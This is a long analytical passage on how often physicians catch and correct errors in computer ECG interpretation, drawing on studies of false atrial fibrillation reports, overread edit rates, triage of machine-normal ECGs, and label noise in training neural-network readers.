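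Five of the 12 later received a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service, to which Swedish physicians refer everyone who starts anticoagulants. Lindow and colleagues suggest making the service responsible for a skilled overread of each patient's ECG. This would involve far fewer tracings than reviewing every ECG, and it would happen when a false diagnosis leads to long-term treatment.

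In *Erroneous electrocardiographic interpretations and its clinical implications* (2023), a heart rhythm specialist rechecked 4,969 emergency department ECGs whose diagnoses were already confirmed. The specialist found 101 errors, of which 59 were false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, or 2.6% of the 2,282 ECGs with that confirmed diagnosis. The paper's percentages imply that 7 patients were inappropriately given anticoagulants and 20 were inappropriately given beta-blockers, and that 42 of the errors led to a cardiology consultation. The study did not count the errors that physicians had fixed before the diagnoses were confirmed, so it gives no correction rate.

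### Why the correction rates differ

Physicians at a Korean hospital seem to have corrected the machine's errors much more reliably than those in Sweden. For *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2012), Bae, Lee and colleagues had two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs regardless of the program's reading, so they could count both false and missed diagnoses. The program correctly identified atrial fibrillation on 840 ECGs, reported it falsely on 98 and missed it on 119. Physicians corrected all but 17 of the 217 errors (92%). Some of the 17 patients had inappropriate tests or treatment, but none suffered serious consequences.

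The 92% correction rate is not directly comparable with the other rates because it includes missed cases, and because Bae and colleagues also counted an error as corrected if the computer changed its own interpretation after a repeat ECG. If all 17 uncorrected errors were false reports of atrial fibrillation, the correction rate for false reports alone would be 81 of 98, or 83%. Lindow and colleagues quote 85% for the same study, which would fit if about 15 of the 17 were false reports.

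A 2019 study by Smith, an emergency physician, and colleagues examined physicians' overreads of Veritas, a conventional program. When the program was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the overread was right in 62% of cases (confidence interval 52% to 71%). However, the paper's discussion, as quoted in *Atrial fibrillation?* on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, gives 62% as the share of program errors that the overread failed to correct. The other numbers support 62% as the share corrected. The discussion reports 38 wrong overreads, or 7.6% of all cases, which implies 500 cases. The confidence interval implies about 100 program errors, so 38 wrong overreads would leave about 62% corrected.

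| Study | Reviewer | Machine errors | Left uncorrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues, all errors | Ordering physician or repeat ECG | 217 | 17 | 92% |
| Bae and colleagues, false reports only | Ordering physician or repeat ECG | 98 | at most 17 | at least 83% |
| Bogun and colleagues | Ordering physician | 382 | 92 | 76% |
| Smith and colleagues | Overreading physician | about 100 | 38 | 62% |
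| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care physician | 77 | 36 | 53% |

Chance does not explain the gap between the rates in the Swedish study and Bogun and colleagues' hospital study. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 64% for the Swedish study and 71% to 80% for the hospital study.

Lindow and colleagues attribute the gap to the readers. Primary care physicians need a very broad range of knowledge, and they cite evidence that residents in the field read ECGs poorly and do not improve over time. The setting may matter too, because a hospital patient is likely to have more ECGs and see more physicians, so an error has more chances to be noticed, while a primary care physician may have to decide alone from a single tracing.

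The errors may also have been harder to spot in Sweden. Lindow and colleagues note that several were not easy to detect. On one tracing, small P waves preceded most beats but showed up best in a single lead. Correction rates can vary a good deal with the difficulty of the error, even when the readers stay the same. Lindow and colleagues report that in Hillson's randomised trial, 24% of physicians corrected one wrong rhythm statement and only 10% corrected another.

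If a program avoids the obvious mistakes, those that remain will be harder to catch, so physicians may correct a smaller share of them even if they are just as careful. This could account for part of the difference between Bogun's study, where the program was wrong in 35% of patients, and Lindow's, where it was wrong in 9%. It does not explain the Korean result, because about 10% of that program's reports of atrial fibrillation were false, much as in Sweden, yet far fewer of the errors went uncorrected.

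Many false diagnoses can remain even when physicians correct a high share of the computer's errors. If physicians kept every correct computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, which neither study checked, then 92 of the 795 patients (11.6%) with that diagnosis after review in Bogun's study would not have had the condition. In Lindow's study, counting only the cases with a recorded reading, the figure would be 36 of 935 (3.9%). The Swedish physicians in Lindow's study corrected a smaller share of the errors, but their program had made far fewer.

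### The cardiologist who knows the patient

*Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis* (Anh, Krishnan and Bogun, 2006) compared how often readers corrected the machine's errors, by specialty and role. Cardiologists reading ECGs for their own patients corrected 94% of the errors, other treating physicians corrected 71%, and overreading cardiologists corrected 72%.

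Overreading cardiologists left 28 of every 100 machine errors uncorrected, while treating cardiologists left 6. Both groups had specialist training, so training cannot explain the whole difference. The guidelines rely on a specialist's formal overread, but it was about as good at catching these errors as an ordinary treating physician's reading.

A cardiologist's overread could still help as a second check. If a treating physician who is not a cardiologist misses 29% of the machine's errors and the overreading cardiologist independently misses 28%, both will miss about 8% (0.29 × 0.28). In practice the share is probably higher, because both see the same printed statement and one reader is more likely to misread a tracing that the other has misread. The overread also helps less than the calculation suggests if it arrives after treatment has started.

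Anh, Krishnan and Bogun attribute the uncorrected errors to the overreading cardiologist's lack of clinical context. Knowing the patient can affect which other rhythms a reader considers and how hard the reader looks for P waves, even though cardiologists define atrial fibrillation by the tracing alone.

In a case on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, a patient in their sixties with chronic lung disease and heart failure had chest pain and shortness of breath. The computer reported atrial fibrillation, and the overreading physician confirmed it. The blog's author instead found sinus rhythm with many extra atrial beats. Ken Grauer, an associate editor, thought the rhythm behaved like multifocal atrial tachycardia, in which several places in the atria fire in turn. Multifocal atrial tachycardia is as irregular as atrial fibrillation but has P waves of different shapes, and it occurs mostly in people with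 severe lung disease or an acute illness. A physician who knew about the lung disease would have had a reason to look for it. Even without that history, a physician could have found the P waves on the tracing, although Grauer admits that noise made their different shapes hard to see at first.

Knowledge of the patient can also make a false diagnosis more believable. Heckel, Feldman and colleagues, in *To Fib or Not to Fib*, describe a man transferred to a Philadelphia hospital after several strokes. His morning and afternoon ECGs showed normal sinus rhythm, but a first-year resident noted atrial fibrillation after reviewing alerts from telemetry (continuous heartbeat monitoring). The man started anticoagulants for a rhythm he did not have. Atrial fibrillation is a common cause of stroke, so his history may have made the alerts more convincing. The error came from a monitor rather than a 12-lead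 printout, but a treating physician could make the same mistake with either.

The results of Anh, Krishnan and Bogun also indicate that context alone is not enough, since the other treating physicians knew their patients and still corrected only 71% of the errors. If context explains the cardiologists' advantage, it seems to help mainly readers skilled enough to use it.

The number of tracings each reader handles is an obvious alternative explanation, since a treating cardiologist usually reads one tracing to answer a question about one patient. Grauer, who used to overread ECGs for many other clinicians, recalls that the computer's text saved "LOTS of time" when there was a large stack to read. A reader who relies on the text for speed may look less closely at each tracing. The treating cardiologist also has to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, which is a strong reason to check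 the tracing carefully.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of volume from that of missing context, because the overreading cardiologist works through a queue and knows little about the patients. Researchers could test the effect of context by giving overreading cardiologists the same queue with and without a short clinical summary for each patient. If the summaries raised the correction rate, missing context would be at least part of the problem; if not, speed or lack of responsibility for the patient would be a more likely cause.

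Case selection could also produce some of the gap. Many of the cardiologists' own patients have earlier ECGs and a known rhythm history, which would make a false statement easier to recognise. But their tracings may also be more complicated, which would make the 94% more impressive. A fair test would compare the two groups of cardiologists on the same ECGs.

Small numbers are also a concern, particularly for the treating cardiologists. The difference between 94% and 72% would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 20 errors in each group, but would easily meet it with 50. Anh and Bogun had both worked on the 2004 study, in which ordering physicians corrected 76% of the errors overall. If the two papers describe the same patients, cardiologists must have ordered about a fifth of the ECGs, or roughly 80 of the 382, for rates of 94% and 71% to average 76%. The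 difference would then be too large to attribute to chance, though the 94% would still be based on only about five missed errors.

In nine cases in the Swedish records, the primary care physician asked a cardiologist to interpret the ECG, and the cardiologist corrected the machine every time. Readers who catch 72% of errors would catch all nine only about 5% of the time, compared with 57% for readers who catch 94%. The consulted cardiologists therefore look more like Anh's treating cardiologists than the overreading ones, although nine cases are very few. A consulted cardiologist gives one tracing full attention because a colleague has asked about it. But a physician who asks for help may already doubt the machine, so these cases probably differ from those in which nobody asked.

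If those nine were among the 41 corrections, the primary care physicians corrected 32 of the other 68 errors (47%) on their own.

*Consult requests by emergency department (ED) or medical teams* (Stoneman, Colbert and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 consultations by a specialist cardiology nurse over six months at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. The nurse judged that the machine had falsely reported atrial fibrillation in 19 cases, in which the referring clinicians had believed the diagnosis was confirmed, and had missed atrial flutter in the other two. The series can hardly be typical, since it contains no correct reports of atrial fibrillation, and the nurse's own reading served as the reference diagnosis, so the numbers cannot be used to estimate how often either the machine or the nurse was right.

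### What the records leave out

Bogun's team, like Lindow's, searched only for positive statements and so could not count the arrhythmias the machine missed. In the Korean study, missed cases made up 119 of the machine's 217 errors about atrial fibrillation, or 55%.

The Korean program missed 12.4% of the ECGs with atrial fibrillation (119 of 959). If the Swedish program had missed the same share of patients, it would have failed to report atrial fibrillation or flutter in about 127 people in Kronoberg, in addition to the 899 it identified correctly. This estimate is rough because the programs and patients were different, but it suggests that missed arrhythmias could easily outnumber the 89 false reports.

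Missed arrhythmias can also do more damage than false ones. Missed atrial fibrillation may have led to the stroke of the man with a pacemaker on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog. None of the machine statements that the blog reproduces for his paced tracings mentioned atrial fibrillation, so a study like Bogun's would not have found these tracings. K. Wang, the second specialist who commented on the case, explains that such errors go uncorrected because readers see a regular beat after each pacing spike, conclude that the pacemaker is working, and stop before checking the atrial rhythm.

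Medical records also cannot prove that the machine's text caused a physician's mistake. A physician who accepted a false report of atrial fibrillation might have misread the tracing without it. When the computer's text was hidden, Tsai's residents still made the same mistakes as the computer about half as often as when they saw it. If the same ratio applied in Kronoberg, the physicians would have made about 18 of the 36 uncorrected errors without seeing the machine's text. The ratio could well be different for primary care physicians who knew their patients, and measuring it would require readings they made before seeing the printed diagnosis.

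## What reviewing physicians change, and whether it alters care

Many hospitals keep both the machine's original text and the report the physician signed. Software can compare the two without anyone rereading a tracing, so researchers can count physicians' edits on far more ECGs than experts could review. These counts do not show what physicians overlooked, or whether a patient's treatment changed along with the report.

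### The edits at Cedars-Sinai

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the original reports from GE's 12SL program with the final reports at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2023. The analysis covered 159,630 reports finalised by 104 physicians, who changed 49,889 of them, or 31.3%.

Any difference in wording counted as an edit, so removing a false diagnosis of heart attack counted the same as rephrasing a correct statement. Physicians typed their changes as free text, which meant wording could easily vary from one physician to another.

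To see what the edits were about, Chiu and colleagues tracked 69 diagnostic terms in nine groups. The table gives six of the groups.

| Group of terms | Times the program used one | Times physicians deleted one | Share deleted | Times physicians added one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 1,133 | 659 | 58.2% | 2,195 |
| Poor blood supply and infarcts | 18,499 | 7,290 | 39.4% | 869 |
| Premature beats | 7,181 | 2,522 | 35.1% | 1,158 |
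| Abnormal rhythms | 17,555 | 4,971 | 28.3% | 6,589 |
| Conduction disorders | 16,230 | 3,972 | 24.5% | 2,183 |
| Sinus rhythm | 25,363 | 1,245 | 4.9% | 1,619 |

These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only the edited reports. The program's text included "sinus rhythm" in 25,363 reports and lacked it in 24,526, which adds up to 49,889, the number of edited reports. The 44.6% deletion rate for "anterior infarct" also covers only edited reports. Physicians deleted 1,371 of these statements, which implies that about 3,070 edited reports contained one. If the same number of unedited reports also contained one, the deletion rate across all reports would be 22%. The true rate depends on how many unedited reports had the statement, but it must be lower than 44.6% if any did.

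The program's main problem with pacemakers seems to have been failing to report them. Physicians added pacemaker terms more than three times as often as they deleted them, and their edits raised the number of reports mentioning an "electronic ventricular pacemaker" from 446 to 2,036. This is consistent with programs often missing the weak pulses of modern pacemakers. Some of the deletions were probably changes of wording. Physicians removed "atrial tracking ventricular paced rhythm" from 116 of the 126 edited reports that contained it, and many of those patients presumably did have a pacemaker. A more important change was the removal of the program's statement of a suspected, unspecified pacemaker failure from 139 of the 154 edited reports that contained it.

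Physicians added "prolonged QT interval" to 2,565 reports, more often than any other term. The diagnostic text contained nothing to prompt them, so they must have looked at the measurements or the tracing. These additions are the clearest sign in the study that physicians checked some ECGs independently. However, nobody counted the long QT intervals that both the program and the physician left out.

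Physicians deleted about eight terms for poor blood supply or infarcts for every one they added. The Japanese task force found that programs report heart attacks too readily, but in the Polish audit, the largest group of errors was missed signs of poor blood supply. Omissions are also harder to notice, because there is no text to question. This imbalance could therefore come from a program that reports too much, readers who seldom find what it leaves out, or both.

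### Whose edits they were

The hospital recorded 769,088 resting ECGs in those years, but Chiu and colleagues excluded some in ways that affect the result. They left out reports that no physician had reviewed, so the study cannot show how often the overread never took place. They also left out physicians with extremely high edit rates, such as those who changed more than 95% of their reports. That is reasonable, since these physicians were probably rewriting everything to their own taste. But the paper does not describe excluding or separately analyzing physicians who changed almost nothing, whose overreads are the most likely to be nominal.

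Eight physicians had read so many ECGs that the team kept only a random 10,000 from each. Those eight still supplied half of all the reports analysed, while the median physician supplied 177, so their habits strongly affect the averages. In edited reports, the eight deleted 76.0% of the program's pacemaker terms, while the others deleted 51.3%. The eight may have been better at recognising pacemaker errors, or they may have preferred different wording.

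The paper also reports that more experienced physicians tended to edit more, but the editing rate did not rise steadily with experience. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%. Half the reports came from eight physicians, so one or two heavy editors could have produced the peak in the middle.

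### Did better software reduce the editing?

The edit rate fell from 42.2% in 2011/12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that improvements in the program may explain this, since newer versions had lower edit rates. Based on their table of software versions, though, such improvements are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

| Period | Reports | Edit rate | Share from version 22 | Share from version 23 |
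|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011/12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2013/14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015/16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017/18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 72% | 0% |
| 2019/20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 2% | 98% |

Editing rose sharply when version 22 took over in 2015/16. It then fell by almost half between 2017/18 and 2019/20, while version 22 still produced most of the reports. Version 23 had arrived by then but accounted for only 1,722 reports. Physicians edited about 2,601 reports in 2019/20. Even if none of those came from version 23, the edit rate for the remaining reports would be

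2,601 / (11,973 − 1,722) = 25.4%

which is still 14 points below the rate for 2017/18.

In the table, the edit rate for version 22 alone also fell, from at least 40.7% in 2015/16 to at most 33.4% in 2019/20, so a change of version cannot account for that drop. In 2015/16, physicians edited about 4,567 reports, and 1,111 reports came from other versions. If they edited all 1,111 of those, they still edited 3,456 of version 22's 8,489 reports. In 2019/20, if every edit was to a version 22 report, they edited 2,601 of 7,784.

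A change in which physicians read the ECGs might explain the drop in the editing rate. The number of reports in the analysis varied about fivefold between periods, far more than a hospital's ECG volume is likely to vary, so the mix of physicians probably changed too. If a physician who edited many reports retired, the rate would drop even if the program and the other physicians' diligence stayed the same. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for turnover or for changing practices at the hospital. The patients may also have changed, or physicians may have started to look less closely.

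Version 23 may still be better than its predecessors, and the edit rate was lowest in the year when it produced nearly all the reports. But the edit rate rose by four percentage points when its share of reports went from 14% to 51%.

### What goes into an edit rate

An edit rate combines the program's errors, the physicians' success in catching them, and edits that have nothing to do with errors. Suppose each report contains one statement, which is either right or wrong. Then

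edit rate = e × c + s

where e is the share of reports that are wrong, c is the correction rate, and s is the share of all reports that physicians change for other reasons, such as style. Three different changes can produce the same fall in the edit rate. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 reports, chosen to give a fall close to the one at Cedars-Sinai between 2017/18 and 2019/20.

| Situation | Wrong reports | Correction rate | Other edits | Total edits | Errors left |
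|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 250 | 80% | 200 | 400 | 50 |
| Better program | 25 | 80% | 200 | 220 | 5 |
| Lighter review | 250 | 8% | 200 | 220 | 230 |
| Less restyling | 250 | 80% | 20 | 220 | 50 |

The edit rate is 22% in each of the last three rows, but the number of errors left in the final reports ranges from 5 to 230. If physicians began checking far less carefully, a hospital that tracked only its edit rate could conclude that the software had improved.

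Older audits suggest that many of the edits at Cedars-Sinai may have been minor. Guglin and Thatai's two cardiologists disagreed significantly with the computer on 9.9% of ECGs, across all kinds of diagnosis. If the rate of significant errors at Cedars-Sinai was similar, at least 21 of the 31.3 percentage points were minor edits, and physicians could have made half as many edits without missing a significant error. The comparison is rough because the hospitals, patients and program versions differed.

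Chiu and colleagues conclude that their findings underline the "indispensable role of physician oversight". The QT and pacemaker statements that physicians added support the idea that they contribute something, but the edit rate doesn't, because it would be just as high if most edits were cosmetic.

Separating the three quantities requires other measurements. Running two versions of the program on the same tracings, as GE did, isolates changes in the program. Blind expert readings of a random sample give the correction rate, provided the sample includes reports that physicians left unedited, since those contain the errors they missed. If 500 such readings found 50 machine errors and physicians had corrected 35 of them, the estimated correction rate would be 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish careful review from nominal review, but not to detect a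 small decline in the correction rate. Hospitals can also plant known errors in reports and count how many the physicians correct.

Existing records could rule out some explanations without new readings. If the same physician edited fewer reports from the same software version in 2019 than in 2016, neither turnover nor new software could explain that decline.

### From a different reading to a different treatment

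A second reading helps the patient only if it corrects an error in the first, calls for different treatment, and reaches the treating clinician in time for them to act on it. Researchers have counted how many disagreements between emergency physicians and cardiologists called for different treatment.

Westdrop, Gratton and Watson (1992), in *Emergency department interpretation of electrocardiograms*, reviewed 716 ECGs at an urban teaching hospital and focused on 143 abnormal ones from patients the emergency department had sent home. These patients stand to gain the most from a late overread because hospital staff are no longer watching them. In 83 of the 143 cases (58.0%), the cardiologist reported an abnormality that the emergency physician had not. The researchers considered 25 of these disagreements likely to be clinically significant, mostly because they involved a missed infarct, poor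 blood supply or an abnormal rhythm. Only two would have changed the patient's care, but the team could not trace 21 of the 83 patients and may have missed other such cases.

The pattern was similar in *Analysis of emergency department interpretation of electrocardiograms* (1994), which covered 300 consecutive ECGs. A cardiologist read the ECGs without seeing the emergency physicians' readings, and a comparison of the two found 154 errors by the emergency physicians. Nine errors were probably clinically important, and 56 were of uncertain importance. Two affected how physicians managed the patient, and none affected the outcome. Senior physicians did not make significantly fewer errors than junior ones.

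Both studies treated the cardiologist's reading as correct, so some errors attributed to the emergency physicians may have been the cardiologist's. Both also measured what a second human reading adds to the first, regardless of who or what had influenced the first, so they are only indirect evidence about machine errors.

In primary care, too, disagreement about a tracing was fairly separate from disagreement about treatment. In *Interpretations of and management actions following electrocardiograms in symptomatic patients*, an expert panel reviewed 300 cases. It disagreed with the general practitioner's reading in 43 of the 265 cases where it could judge the reading, but disagreed with the management in only 15 of those. A physician can misread a minor abnormality and still treat the patient correctly. In another 20 cases, the panel disagreed with the management without disputing the reading.

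Even a low yield can mean many patients at a large hospital. Two patients among Westdrop's 716 ECGs is about 0.3%. At that rate, a hospital recording 100,000 ECGs a year would have about 280 patients whose care a cardiologist's reading ought to change, though with only two cases, the real number could be anywhere from about 30 to 1,000. The overread would help only those whom the hospital could still reach in time.

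### When the second reading arrives

How soon a physician must correct the computer's reading depends on the diagnosis. An artery blocked by a clot has to be opened quickly, because heart muscle dies while it stays closed. The American Heart Association therefore recommends that patients with chest pain have an ECG within ten minutes of arrival and that a clinician look at it immediately. A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation harms patients more slowly, through months or years of anticoagulants. Correcting it the next day would prevent nearly all of that harm, if someone tells the prescriber.

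At University Medical Center Utrecht, a cardiologist or cardiology resident overreads every ECG from other departments within 24 hours, or sooner if a colleague asks. Van de Leur, van Sleuwen and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks*, call this time-consuming. They tested a program that would sort the ECGs by urgency and leave the normal ones without an overread. Physicians did not see its output during the study.

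The program classed 529 patients' ECGs as normal, and 34 of those patients (6.4%) later had a change in treatment, further tests or an admission to cardiology. Little of this can be credited to the routine overread, because physicians had called in a cardiologist for these patients over heart symptoms or other clinical questions, and half of them had known heart disease. Only one had an acute heart condition, and that patient's ECG showed no clear abnormality.

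Among 82 patients whose ECGs the program classed as acute, 27 never saw a cardiologist. In 15 of those 27, the abnormality matched earlier ECGs and needed no action. Records of whether treatment changed after an abnormal ECG are therefore of little use for judging the overread unless they also include the reason.

Hospitals do not always know how long their own overreads take. *Improving ECG Services at a Children's Hospital* describes a switch to a digital system for storing and reading ECGs. The researchers could not measure the delay between recording and reading under the old system, so they compared billing times instead. For a while after the switch, some ECGs got stuck in the machines and never reached the physicians' queue. The hospital fixed this by improving the wireless connection. The study did not check whether the reports were accurate or complete under either system.

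Late reading results from how a service is staffed and organised. *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis* describes a service in which cardiologists read ECGs remotely for places without a cardiologist on site, and software moves suspicious tracings to the front of the queue. Across more than 20,000 reports, the median time to a cardiologist's report was 75 seconds. For major heart attacks it was 375 seconds, because the cardiologists took more care before starting an emergency catheterisation. Reports that arrive within minutes can still influence the first treatment decision, unlike those made the next day.

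The EMOttawa Blog, written for emergency physicians, summarises a Canadian study of patients with acute coronary disease at 51 hospitals. A central laboratory reread the admission ECGs. Patients whose ST elevation (a sign of a blocked artery) the local hospital had missed were less likely to get aspirin, heparin or treatment to reopen the artery than patients whose ST elevation was recognised. Their odds of dying within a year were 2.21 times as high, after adjustment for other known risks. Some of that difference may reflect differences between the two groups that the adjustment didn't capture. Still, the result is a reason to have experts read ECGs before treatment is decided.

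### Triage ECGs that the machine calls normal

In emergency departments, a physician looks at each ECG as soon as a nurse or technician has recorded it at triage, the first assessment that sorts patients by urgency. For *Quantifying Emergency Physician Interruptions due to Electrocardiogram Review*, Ioannides, Brownstein and colleagues observed 20 shifts totalling 150 hours and counted 211 ECG reviews. Three-quarters of the reviews took less than 30 seconds, and 102 of the 211 interrupted another task. In the busiest zone, physicians reviewed 2.8 ECGs an hour.

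Some emergency physicians have therefore proposed skipping or delaying the physician's immediate review when the computer interpretation is "normal". Several studies have examined how safe that would be.

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues collected 855 triage ECGs at the University of North Carolina for *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (2017). The program labeled 222 of them normal, and cardiologists disagreed with 13 of those readings. Two emergency physicians reviewed the 13 ECGs, and one of the physicians thought that one patient should have had a bed immediately.

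Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, studied 2,275 ECGs with these computer readings at a large hospital in Massachusetts. The program prints "otherwise normal" when it finds only something minor, such as a slow sinus rhythm. The study looked mainly for ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), the kind of heart attack that usually calls for emergency catheterisation. Cardiologists disagreed with 74 of the readings but found no STEMI, and no patient left with a diagnosis of a heart attack or a related acute condition. The hospital discharged 98.6% of these patients from the emergency department.

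*Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,051 ECGs that the computer had read as normal at Charles-Le Moyne Hospital in Quebec. The emergency physicians, reading in real time, disagreed with the computer on 23. Three of those patients then received different care. Two went urgently to the catheterisation laboratory, and one went to the resuscitation area and had a coronary angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) the next day.

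| Study | Machine-normal ECGs | Cardiologists disagreed | Urgent cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 13 (5.9%) | 1, according to one of two physicians |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275, including "otherwise normal" | 74 (3.3%) | 0 |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 14 (1.3%) | 3 |

All three hospitals used GE's 12SL program, so the results don't show how other manufacturers' machines perform. Deutsch's team found no urgent cases and the Quebec team found three, a difference that chance could barely explain. If the true rate was the same at both hospitals, all three cases would fall in the smaller Quebec group about 3% of the time. Two teams report a negative predictive value, the share of "normal" readings that missed nothing important. It was 99% in Hughes's study and, for STEMI alone, 100% in Deutsch's.

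### Why a high predictive value is not enough

A negative predictive value can be close to 100% even when a program misses many heart attacks, because few patients who get an ECG at triage are having a heart attack. Suppose a department records 10,000 triage ECGs, the program calls 4,000 of them normal, and 100 patients have a blocked artery. If 10 of those 100 patients have ECGs that the program calls normal, it has missed a tenth of the blocked arteries, but its negative predictive value is still 3,990 / 4,000, or 99.75%. Deutsch and colleagues note that they could not calculate the share of heart attacks missed, because they collected only the normal readings.

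The cardiologists' agreement may also be inflated. At Deutsch's hospital they entered their readings as usual, presumably with the word "normal" already on the report. Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol*, hid the machine's reading from two cardiologists in northwestern England and found much less agreement. Of the 153 ECGs the machine had called normal, both cardiologists agreed with it on 106, only one agreed on 38, and neither agreed on 9. They therefore disagreed with the machine in 56 of 306 individual readings, or 18%, compared with 1% to 6% in the other studies. The English hospital used a different machine, a Mindray R12, and its cardiologists may have counted smaller abnormalities, so anchoring on the machine's reading is only one possible reason for the gap.

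Stanley and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 94.1%, but they counted a "normal" reading as correct if either cardiologist accepted it. Requiring both to accept it would lower the figure to 69.3%. They judged that none of the disputed tracings needed immediate review or would have changed the patient's management.

Their hospital went further than the others and stopped requiring clinicians to review ECGs that the computer had read as normal. Among patients sent on to a same-day care unit, the average time from ECG to arrival there fell from 9.9 hours to 3.4. Reviewing an ECG usually takes under 30 seconds, so such a large drop is surprising. It could be real if ECGs had been waiting hours for review, but the comparison covered only five days before the change and a similar period after it, and the researchers warn that a new computer system had made the recorded times less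 reliable. They did not report what later happened to the patients whose ECGs nobody had reviewed.

### The missed cases

Opponents of the proposal have mostly responded by citing individual patients. Smith objected that the 222 normal ECGs in Hughes's study were far too few to show that people could stop reading them. *Just a few cases that the computer called "normal"*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, asks whether a physician would be content to be 97% sure of not missing an emergency, the lower end of the study's confidence interval, and then gives examples from the blog's files.

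McLaren (2022), writing for the teaching site Emergency Medicine Cases, describes a 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion whose ECG the computer labelled normal. The main artery at the front of the heart was blocked. Unusually large T waves and the loss of some of the usual upward deflections in the chest leads pointed to the blockage. The clinicians missed these signs and relied on repeated blood tests, and the patient waited 22 hours for the artery to be opened. By then the heart was pumping less well.

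In another of McLaren's cases, the machine labeled the ECG of a 60-year-old with two weeks of exertional chest pain normal. The ECG had changed since an earlier tracing in a way that suggested an artery had closed and reopened. Someone noticed the changes at triage, and an angiogram three days later showed a 95% blockage.

Such cases show that a "normal" label can be dangerously wrong, but not how often, since nobody knows how many correct "normal" readings there are for each wrong one. They also give mixed evidence on the value of an immediate look, which worked for the 60-year-old, while the 50-year-old's clinicians saw the tracing and missed the problem. According to a systematic review cited by the EMOttawa Blog, practising physicians read ECGs correctly 69% of the time on average, and cardiologists and cardiology fellows 75%.

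The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a miss. Deutsch's team looked for STEMI and for acute diagnoses made during the same hospital visit, and did not follow patients afterwards. Smith and McLaren are concerned with any coronary blockage, including those that do not raise the ST segment enough to meet the formal STEMI criteria. By their standard, a cardiologist who applies those criteria correctly can agree with the machine and still miss such a blockage. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not settle the question for these blockages.

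Their recommendation is also narrower than the one critics sometimes attack. A physician would still read an ECG that the computer labelled normal, but not until examining the patient. The risk depends on the length of the wait, which can be hours in a crowded department. Their study did not test this delay, because an emergency physician saw every tracing immediately, as usual.

These studies together allow a rough estimate of the benefit and risk of postponing review of machine-normal ECGs. In the shifts that Ioannides's team observed, a physician reviewed about 10.5 ECGs per shift, and about five of those reviews were interruptions. If 40% of the ECGs were machine-normal, as at Deutsch's hospital, postponing them would spare each physician about four reviews and two interruptions per shift. At the rate found in Quebec, one machine-normal ECG in 350 would belong to a patient who needed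 urgent care, so each physician would postpone such a patient's ECG about once every 80 shifts. At 30 seconds per ECG, finding one such patient would take roughly three hours of reviewing machine-normal ECGs, with a range of about one hour to more than eight based on the Quebec study's confidence interval.

Three hours of a physician's time is worthwhile if it gets someone to the catheterisation laboratory sooner. The main drawback is the mistakes that physicians make after being interrupted, which none of these studies measured. Until those are measured, immediate review seems worth keeping at least for patients with chest pain, who made up 58% of Deutsch's group and whose treatment is the most urgent.

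## Neural-network readers and reports that a physician cannot check by eye

Rule-based programs built into the ECG machine are still the clinical standard for automated interpretation, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*. Neural-network readers are harder for a physician to check because they apply no written criteria that the physician could look up. Some also report conditions, such as high pressure in the lung arteries, that leave no sign on the tracing that a physician would recognise.

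### Learning from labelled tracings

A rule-based program applies written criteria to its measurements, whereas a neural network learns from examples that pair the voltages, or a picture of the tracing, with the correct answer. The network can be trained without anyone specifying which features matter. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of the field, reports training collections of hundreds of thousands to millions of ECGs.

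The network is a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights. For each tracing and each diagnosis it produces a value p between 0 and 1. The training software compares p with the label y, which is 1 if the example has the diagnosis and 0 if it does not, and calculates a penalty. A common formula is

penalty = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

If the label is 1, the penalty is about 0.1 for an output of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an output of 0.1. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times across the whole collection.

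Over a large group of similar tracings, the average penalty is lowest when p equals the share that carry the label. The network therefore learns to predict the labels, including their mistakes. Developers often use physicians' confirmed reports as labels because hospitals already have many of them.

Suppose an older program printed "atrial fibrillation" on 100 similar tracings of sinus rhythm with extra beats. If physicians corrected 76 of them, a network trained on the confirmed reports would learn to score such tracings at about 0.24. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would not report atrial fibrillation, so training would remove the old program's error. If physicians corrected only 24, the network would learn a score of about 0.76 and repeat the error on every tracing of this kind. Both correction rates are realistic, since ordering physicians corrected 76% of false reports in Bogun's hospital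 study, and 24% of physicians corrected one of the wrong rhythm statements in Hillson's trial.

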